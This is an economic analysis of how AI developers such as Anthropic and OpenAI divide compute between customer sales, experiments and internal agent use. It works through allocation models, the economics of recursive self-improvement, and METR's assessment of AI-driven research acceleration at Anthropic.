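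The second goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI reports "strong progress", but its usage data from August show that high-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named. The change between the two models is some movement towards the second goal, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of interviews.

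### Google's code figures

Google has disclosed how much of its new code AI generates, but this is an even less direct indicator of compute. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* gives the share as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the results. These percentages cover all of Google, so they can't show how much Google DeepMind uses models for AI research. In *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Fraga (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the percentage had lost relevance and that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

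Some DeepMind employees also have permission to use Claude Code. Anthropic would record their tokens as customer use, although DeepMind uses them to develop its own models, so any count of Google's internal inference would miss them.

### Why heavy use needn't mean useful output

Failed attempts use tokens as well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems. If a failure uses as many tokens as a success, an agent needs about 1.3 attempts' worth of tokens for each monitoring task it completes and four attempts' worth for each inference coding task. Inference coding would then look about three times as large in the usage figures for the same number of completed tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that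 seemingly completed assignments can also contain mistakes that people must spend considerable time correcting.

Running time has a similar weakness. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full agent-workday even if nothing goes wrong, and four agents that try the same fix in parallel add four. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against treating 3.1 agent-workdays as equivalent to three extra researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold after December. In context, this must mean the output of that employee's agents, since it is implausible that OpenAI's researchers are making discoveries 124 times as fast.

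Even good code helps only as much as the rest of the work allows. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, considered what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied about productivity. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can add only so much code. One reader of Kwa's post worked through a case in which engineers had split their time evenly between coding and other work, and each project needed both in fixed proportions. Even instantaneous coding would then only double their output. An eightfold increase means either that AI also sped up the other work, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing. Anthropic has evidence of both. It reports that staff now build exploratory tools and fix old problems they would otherwise have left alone, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

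Self-reported productivity gains are smaller than those measured in lines of code. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research work Claude leads, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, and that none of the measured tasks ran entirely without people. The 26% figure is closer to a measure of useful work than tokens or lines of code, and it is far below the 90% of code that Claude was writing a month later. METR separately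 found that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which suggests that AI's useful work was still substantial.

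## When is compute worth more inside the company than sold to customers?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, agent work that sells for $600 costs the company about $90 to produce. Suppose an engineer at the company uses those tokens on a job worth $300. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the company comes out at least $210 ahead. If a customer was waiting to buy the same tokens, the company gives up $600 to get $300, and it should have made the engineer wait. That $600 is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. Because it depends on customer demand, the same internal job can be worth running one month and not the next.

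### The allocation problem

A developer's stock of chips is more or less fixed for a few months at a time, because it orders most of its capacity a year or more ahead. Call that stock K. The developer chooses how much of it to use for serving customers (s), for experiments and training (e), and for running finished models for its own staff (i). It wants to make this sum as large as possible:

profit = R(s) + B(i) + δ × V(e, i) − c × (s + e + i)

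subject to s + e + i ≤ K

R(s) is this year's revenue from customers, after commissions to the cloud companies that resell the models. B(i) is whatever internal inference earns or saves this year, for instance by doing work that the developer would otherwise pay people to do. V(e, i) is the extra profit in later years from better models, which depends on both experiments and how much AI helps staff. The discount factor, δ, converts later profit into today's money. If the profit arrives in a year and the developer wants a 25% return for waiting, δ is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The running cost of a unit of compute, such as its electricity, is c. The price of the chips doesn't appear because the developer has already committed to paying it, however the chips are used.

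The developer gains by moving capacity from a use where the last unit earns little to one where it earns more. It can stop when the last unit earns the same everywhere:

R′(s) = δ × V′(e) = B′(i) + δ × V′(i) = c + λ

A prime marks the gain from one more unit in that use. Lambda (λ) is the profit the developer would make from owning one more unit of capacity. It is zero when some chips are idle and positive when the developer has more useful work than its chips can do.

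The more compute a use already has, the less an additional unit earns. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that research has logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement. In his example, a company that raises its research compute from $50 billion to $70 billion gets a model only 1.4 times as large. It might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

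### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute. Its revenue, in millions of dollars, is 600 × ln(s), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of serving compute adds about $416 million. Its later profit is 375 × ln(e) + 125 × ln(i), or 300 × ln(e) + 100 × ln(i) after applying a discount factor of 0.8. In this example, internal inference helps only with research, so B is zero.

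The last unit then earns 600 ÷ s from customers, 300 ÷ e in experiments and 100 ÷ i in internal inference. These are equal when the developer gives 60 units to customers, 30 to experiments and 10 to its staff, and the last unit in each use earns $10 million. If a unit costs $2 million to run, λ is $8 million. The table shows how the best split changes with circumstances.

| Case | Serving | Experiments and training | Internal inference | Value of the last research unit |
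|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 30 | 10 | $10.0m |
| Internal inference becomes twice as valuable | 54.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 | $11.0m |
| Customers want only 40 units | 40 | 45 | 15 | $6.7m |
| Research becomes three times as valuable because next year's market is larger | 33.3 | 50 | 16.7 | $18.0m |

When internal inference becomes twice as valuable, the developer almost doubles the compute it uses for it, stopping short because each unit taken from another use makes the units left there more valuable. About two-thirds of the extra capacity comes from customers and the rest from experiments. Better internal agents can therefore reduce the compute available for training, at least until the developer gets more chips.

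### What internal use costs when chips are scarce

When chips are idle, internal use costs only c, which can be close to zero for a company that rents its chips. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, listed by Tom's Hardware, require a minimum payment regardless of use, so Anthropic saves little by leaving those chips idle overnight. It can use those hours for work that can wait, such as generating training data.

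But low customer demand alone doesn't leave chips idle. In the third row of the table, customers want only 40 units, and researchers use the other 60. An agent that takes one of those 60 units displaces an experiment worth $6.7 million. That is less than the $10 million sale it would have displaced in the starting case, but more than three times the running cost.

When customers want more compute than a developer can supply, using it internally means giving up sales. Anthropic says it has consistently been in this position, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry-wide shortage, even though large cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In a shortage, the opportunity cost of Anthropic's staff using Claude is closer to the list price Anthropic assigns to that use than to the cost of the computing. If customers would have bought all those tokens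 at list prices, Anthropic has given up more in sales each month since April than it pays its staff in cash. This is an upper limit, because customers probably wouldn't have bought that many at full price.

A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between internal use and sales by renting more chips. Internal use then costs no more than the rent on the replacement chips. Anthropic rented about half its compute in the third quarter. As long as the rented chips, though more expensive, cost less than the revenue they would support, the company should have kept renting until it met customer demand. A lasting shortage suggests that it couldn't find enough chips to rent.

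Rental prices also matter to a developer with spare chips, because it can rent them to a rival. SpaceX's share-offering document, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes compute that the company can use for its own Grok models or provide to outside customers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for some of that capacity through May 2029. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the same time, so it presumably expected the chips it rented out to earn more from Anthropic than from Grok. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the chips back if its own models start to earn more from them.

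### Average revenue and marginal revenue

Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, counting all its chips, including those used for research. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, it earned about $6.80 per dollar of serving costs alone in the first half of the year, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. The analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), estimates that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million and brings Anthropic up to $50 million in revenue.

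These are all averages, but the decision depends on marginal revenue, which is what the next unit of serving compute would bring in. In the starting case above, customers pay about $2,457 million for 60 units, an average of $41 million each, but the last unit brings in only $10 million. A manager who relied on the average might move ten units from experiments to customers and expect about $410 million in extra revenue. The move would actually bring in $92 million and reduce later profit by $122 million.

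Marginal revenue is usually below the price because a company has to cut its price to sell more, and existing customers get the lower price too. The standard formula is:

marginal revenue = price × (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

Elasticity here is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. At a price of $50 million per megawatt, selling another megawatt brings in $25 million if the elasticity is 2, but only $10 million if it is 1.25, which would barely cover the cost of the compute.

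The formula assumes that everyone who wants to buy at the current price can do so. When a developer is turning customers away, it can sell the next unit without cutting its price, so marginal revenue may be close to the average. How close depends on which customers it turns away. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee who hits a usage limit pays nothing extra when the company raises the limit. Refusing that subscriber may still be expensive if they leave for a competitor, so R should include the later sales that depend on today's service. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, had risen tenfold since early August.

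The same article gives reasons to think Anthropic's forgone sales are becoming less valuable. Companies have begun to limit how much their engineers spend on AI, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have pushed staff towards in-house tools. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. If so, Anthropic would give up less revenue by using compute internally, even if Claude became no better at research. But saturation would also reduce V, since a better model is worth less to a company that has run out of customers to sell it to.

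### Apollo's case for internal use

Stix and colleagues argue that selling access to models "may quickly pale" beside what a company could gain by using them itself. Their first reason is that AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a company that could automate their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They cite OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose median estimate for when AI would fully automate his own job was 2029.

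High pay for researchers shows that one more is valuable at today's numbers, but not how much the ten-millionth would add. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automated researchers also need chips to run. If K stays fixed, a developer that keeps adding automated researchers will eventually have more ideas than it can test, and V′(i) will fall. The argument is therefore much stronger for the first few thousand automated researchers than for the last few million.

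A developer that sells tokens gets only their price, while one that uses them internally gets everything they are worth to it. Suppose a customer would make $10 from tokens that sell for $2. The developer is better off keeping them if it can make more than $2 from them itself, even if it uses them far less productively than the customer would. Dylan Patel thinks the gap between what tokens sell for and what they are worth to customers is already large. He says that the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns in profit on them, and that Meta does too, by using models to improve its advertising and keep people on its apps longer.

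A developer keeps all the wages it saves but much less of the value of its research discoveries. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that few technologies spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms, and a discovery that competitors match within six months yields roughly six months of extra profit. Customers also get some of that value. Anthropic told investors that it had cut the cost of using two recent models through lower prices and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If its margins stayed the same, customers received much of the benefit of the greater efficiency.

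Stix and colleagues also expect a "winner takes all" market in which the first company to reach artificial general intelligence gains an advantage that others can't overcome. That would make V enormous and justify giving up a lot of revenue. One economic reason they cite, quoted from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, is that a model is expensive to train and cheap to run, so a leader can quickly capture a large market. But a company with those costs wins by selling as widely as it can. A winner-takes-all market would favour internal use only if the advantage came from research that keeps the leader ahead.

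Amodei doesn't expect a single winner. He compares AI to cloud computing, where high entry costs leave three or four companies with profits that are neither astronomical nor zero. He has an interest in saying so, and he told Patel that his lawyers never want him to use the word "monopoly". His comparison is still a useful check on Apollo's argument, because in such a market a research lead would be worth some months of higher sales.

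Selling compute can also support research. Amodei said companies don't spend all their compute on training because without revenue they couldn't raise money or buy more compute the next year. Dylan Patel similarly said that $10 of inference capacity can bring in $50, which a company can then spend on training. If $30 of that remained after salaries, commissions and other costs, using the original $10 of capacity for research today would have to be worth more than using three times as much next year. It might be, if a year's delay would let a competitor get ahead or if no chips were for sale at any reasonable price. In an ordinary year with chips available, a developer that cared only about research would still sell a lot of tokens.

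Anthropic presents internal use to investors as an investment that builds on itself. In its filing, quoted by Business Standard, the company writes that "the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains", but it gives no estimate of the return.

### Profits outside AI research

A developer could also use its best models to make money in other industries. When Amodei explained why he wouldn't buy unlimited compute, Dwarkesh Patel replied that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use a data centre full of AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own company. Income from this would count towards B if it arrived quickly and V if it took years.

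Trading is the clearest case for keeping a model private. A method for predicting share prices loses value as more traders use it, because their trades move the prices. Selling it to ten firms may bring in less than using it alone. A developer can also sell one trading firm exclusive access to its model instead of becoming a trading firm itself. Dylan Patel says Jane Street has an exclusive contract for an ultrafast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such a contract would let OpenAI charge for exclusivity without supplying the capital, traders or risk controls.

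Those other resources are the main problem with the argument that a developer should capture its customers' profits. Meta gets so much from AI models because billions of people already see its advertisements. If Anthropic kept the tokens it sells to Meta, it would still have no advertisements to improve. In drug development, a patent would let a developer keep much of the profit from a discovery, but the drug would first have to get through clinical trials. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei expects AI to make trials much faster but not instant. At the 25% rate in the example, a dollar of profit earned in eight years is worth about 17 cents today.

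Companies with large businesses of their own have more to gain from using compute internally. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that could analyse detailed data on users' behaviour, plan business strategy or automate scientific research. They quote Elon Musk saying that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match people with what interests them. This takes a great deal of inference that no outside customer pays for. The return comes from people spending more time on the network. Google and Meta have similar opportunities in search and advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer. A developer's other businesses may therefore affect its use of compute as much as the quality of its models does.

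### Does a large research share mean research is worth more?

Anthropic gave at least two-thirds of its compute to research and internal use in the first half of 2026 while customers were asking for more. If it had chosen this split freely and with profit in mind, the last unit of compute in research would have to be worth at least as much as the last unit sold. The size of research's share doesn't show how much that last unit is worth. In the starting case, for example, the developer gives customers twice as much compute as experiments, and the last unit is worth $10 million in both.

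A developer only partly controls how its compute is split between customers and research. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that "you decide the amount of compute first", and that demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion for a year's compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers turn out to want only $30 billion of compute, revenue at the same ratio falls to $90 billion, so the company loses $10 billion and has $70 billion of compute left for research. If they want $70 billion of compute, the company makes a profit of $110 billion and has $30 billion of compute left for research.

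In this account, a company can end up with a large research share because it overestimated demand. Research may then get chips that would have been worth more serving customers if the expected sales had appeared. That may be true of some developers in some years, but not of Anthropic in 2026, when demand beat the forecast and the serving share fell anyway. Either Amodei's toy model leaves out how far a company will protect its research, or Anthropic had commitments it couldn't easily change, such as a training run that would have lost weeks of progress if its chips had gone to customers. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing doesn't disclose how the company decides the split.

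Rapid growth can also explain a large research share. In a comment under the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a reader considers a developer whose compute triples every year and who gives half of it to customers. Next year's serving will take 1.5 times this year's whole fleet. If the developer wants to spend as much on research this year as it will spend on serving the resulting models next year, it needs more chips than it has. The last row of the table shows a milder version, in which next year's market makes research three times as valuable and the best serving share drops from 60% to 33%. The table's numbers are invented, so the close match with Anthropic's split is a coincidence. But the row shows that growth alone could produce a research share of that size, even for a developer that plans to sell everything it makes.

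A company that values research above current sales might still put little total value on running finished models for its staff. Suppose that in the starting case experiments had a weight of 390 and internal inference a weight of 10, instead of 300 and 100. The developer would still keep 40 units for itself, but only one would go to internal inference. The last unit of internal inference would be worth $10 million either way.

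At most, then, Anthropic's split reflects what its managers believed about future profit and whatever else they care about. They may be wrong about profit, and they may want a research lead for reasons other than money. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. A company that believes this will give up sales to keep pace, even if the research wouldn't pay for itself in a less competitive market.

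### Erdil and Barnett's objection

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people greatly overestimate how much of AI's economic value will come from research. They note that US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research contributed about as much, which makes research responsible for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

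Ordinary work is a much larger market for AI than research. They estimate that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers. They put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and think the figure for research is about a fifth of that. They acknowledge that research may be worth more than these data imply. But even if research drove all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, an assumption they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

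Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate researchers first. They looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The others involved physical work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. This argument is less persuasive for AI research, where most of the work happens on a computer and OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. However, Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation, which no developer has reached.

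They conclude from this that AI companies will make more money by automating ordinary office work than by building brilliant assistants for scientists. Anthropic's sales growth since then supports this, as much of it came from businesses paying for help with everyday programming.

Their figures measure value to the whole economy, but a developer cares about the part it can keep. In the earlier example, a customer made $10 from tokens that cost $2. Suppose the same tokens would produce research worth $5 to everyone, of which the developer could keep $3. The sale is worth twice as much to society, but the developer earns more by doing the research. If competitors copied the research so quickly that the developer kept only $1, it would sell the tokens. Erdil and Barnett themselves say that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, which weakens the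 incentive to do it. But customers also keep much of the benefit of what they buy, so the developer's choice depends on how much of the value it can keep in each case.

A company can also gain more from research than society does. If a slightly better model takes $1 billion of sales from a competitor, the developer gains $1 billion in revenue, while customers gain only the small improvement. In a market with three or four strong competitors, sales taken from rivals could be a large part of the private return on research, and they wouldn't appear in national productivity figures.

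The two views also overlap, because much of what AI companies research is how to do ordinary work better. A developer could give most of its chips to research for years and still expect nearly all the resulting profit to come from selling broad automation. Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger against the idea that a developer would stop selling altogether, because a model that could fully replace AI researchers could probably also do the work of many accountants, lawyers and programmers. Internal use would become more valuable, but so would the sales the developer gave up for it.

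## Why might internal use pay more as AI takes over AI research?

A developer gets paid when its model does a customer's accounts, but that work doesn't improve its next model. Using the model for AI research brings in no direct revenue, but it may produce a successor that can do more research on the same chips. If each generation raises the return on internal inference in this way, a split of compute that suits a developer one year could give research too little the next.

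### How the feedback works

Suppose a developer's agents find a training method that reaches the same capability with half the computation. The developer can train a better model on the same chips or, if running a model also takes half the computation, run twice as many copies of the old one. Either way, it has more research capacity for finding the next improvement. But its agents probably tried the most promising ideas first, so the next improvement is likely to take more work. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

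Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. A simple version is:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach a given capability. R is research effort. Lambda (λ) is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. This λ is unrelated to the one for the value of extra capacity in the allocation problem. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

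Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling A doubles the research those chips can do. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates at fixed compute if λ is greater than β, which means that the return to research, r = λ ÷ β, is greater than 1. The table shows one developer with r above 1 and one with r below 1, each taking a year for the first doubling.

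| | λ | β | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Slowing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |

Real algorithms have efficiency ceilings, so the accelerating developer could not reach infinite efficiency after about 75 months, as the projection implies if taken literally. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its possible speed, so its speed can at most double. They expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck.

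### How strong is the loop now?

While people still do much of the research, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds less than 1% to research effort. If it adds p%, the strength of the feedback loop is r × p, and progress keeps accelerating on its own only if r × p is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a strength of about 0.6.

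A loop that weak can still greatly raise the payoff from research. If r is 1 and a developer permanently increases its research effort by 1%, its algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient. That adds 0.6% to research effort, which adds another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. The later rounds may take years, so a developer that discounts future profit will value them less, but it should still count them along with the first improvement when it decides how much compute to keep from customers.

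The finding that the loop is below 1 depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. With the tenfold figure, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so the current 9% would already be enough. They also think the gain has been rising.

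The historical studies agree that better software doesn't speed up its own improvement when research effort stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite two, one by Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and one by Eth and Davidson in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Any acceleration at fixed compute therefore has to come from AI adding to research effort, which requires the developer to use chips for internal inference.

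Research spending offers another check on the strength of the loop. If 1% more of some input raises research output by 0.2%, a developer that minimises its costs will spend 20% of its research budget on that input. Cunningham and colleagues combine this rule with older estimates of how far a better model can substitute for running more copies of a worse one. On those estimates, internal inference would need to take at least about half of research spending for the loop to reach a strength of 1. Even the 9% gain implies a share of 30% to 60%. The rough calculation above for Anthropic put internal use at only 2% to 13% of its research and internal compute in the first half of 2026.

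Staff may be overstating how much AI helps them, or the older estimates, which predate capable agents, may be too low. Developers may also have been running too little internal inference and now be correcting this. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

### When only half of the work speeds up

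A 20-week research project might include ten weeks of work that AI can help with. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the project takes 11 weeks, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If AI makes it 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.1 weeks. However fast AI gets, the project still takes at least ten weeks.

This weakens the feedback from the start. When AI begins to help with half of the work, making the AI 1% faster raises the overall pace by only about 0.5%. In the accelerating case above, that reduces the strength of the loop from 1.5 to 0.75, so progress no longer accelerates on its own. Once AI does its half ten times as fast as people would, making it another 1% faster raises the overall pace by just 0.09%.

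*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a new model can help. A more efficient model does more research per chip, while a more capable one also takes over tasks that only people could do before. In the 20-week project, if AI still working at ten times human speed takes over half of the work people still do, the total falls to 6.5 weeks. This saves much more time than making AI 100 times as fast at what it already does. A developer short of good judgement rather than code would therefore gain little by running more copies of the same model.

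Waiting for experiments is harder to automate away. Researchers who want to know whether a method works on a large model have to train one, and being cleverer doesn't make their chips run faster. Better researchers may need fewer runs, though, because they choose them more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whether the supply of compute for experiments limits the whole loop depends on how far they can reduce the runs they need.

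### Can research labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from developers' past use of staff and compute. They estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount of research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations in total between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

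The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. If σ is above 1, compute and labour replace each other fairly easily. At σ = 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute produces no extra research.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate is 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. But frontier models grew enormously in those years, and so did the compute needed for an experiment at close to full scale. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that compute and labour can't replace each other at all. The estimates differ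 because compute got cheaper relative to wages while each frontier experiment got more expensive. Firms spent a growing share on compute throughout, which suggests substitution if the price of compute was falling, but a need for both inputs if the relevant price was that of a frontier experiment.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, since it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

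The condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as already stated. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a weight of 0.55 in research, the strength of the loop is 0.55 × r, so r must exceed about 1.8. If σ is below 1, automated researchers eventually run out of experiments, and progress then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

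A more capable model can also change how a developer should divide its research compute. Suppose the hypothetical developer that uses 30 units for experiments and 10 for internal inference gets a new model that does four times as much research per unit of inference. Leaving aside its human staff, the developer would maximize research output by multiplying its ratio of inference to experiments by 4^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

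| Elasticity of substitution | Experiments | Internal inference | Automated research labour, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 10 | 30 | 12 times |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 4 times |
| 0 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 times |

If AI researchers can easily substitute for experiments, the developer moves most of its research compute into running the new model. If they can't substitute at all, it cuts internal inference by more than two-thirds, because a few chips can now run all the AI researchers that its experiments can keep busy. Better AI researchers can therefore make internal use more productive while using fewer chips.

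The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, resembles the bottom row. At the end of 2027, the leading company in the forecast runs about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. This takes only about 6% of the company's compute, mainly because the company uses chips specialised for inference. The rest goes to experiments, training, data generation and customers.

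### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has begun to work comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's description, which thezvi quotes, the data they could access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic progress, staff surveys, and Anthropic's spending over time on inference for its agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

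Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though its staff said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, which excluded its newest internal models.

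Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. But METR noted that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

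The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues show how a developer could make faster progress on such tasks, including optimising its own algorithms, than on the broader work customers pay for. Internal use could then bring large gains in the developer's benchmark scores but much smaller gains in its later sales.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.7.

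*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share of that acceleration is below half. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute would also have contributed to the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on research and internal use grew almost fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Tadepalli's formula makes research progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute for experiments grew as fast as that spending, it alone would have multiplied research progress by 2.1, compared with 1.6 for a year in which compute tripled.

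How to divide the credit between AI agents and extra compute is partly a matter of definition, since AI may be the reason the extra experiments were worth running. But the division affects how much compute we think the speed-up requires. An improvement that comes from agents alone uses some tokens, while one that also needs five times the research compute uses chips that could have served a great many customers.

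METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also doesn't rule out Whitfill and Wu's fixed-proportions estimate, because Anthropic was rapidly adding research compute while its agents improved. Its experience therefore doesn't show what would have happened with better agents and the same chips.

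A doubling is also compatible with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself. At a strength of 0.6, progress would eventually settle at 2.5 times its pace without feedback, if the number of researchers and the supply of compute kept growing as before. To detect a stronger loop, METR would need to see the pace keep rising after growth in those inputs stopped accelerating, and one year of data is too little for that.

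Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves even with that evidence. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free access and tokens from the companies it evaluates.

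*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Anthropic's own central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The redactions therefore don't seem to have hidden a larger speed-up than Anthropic disclosed.

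### Why staff report more than the company gains

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

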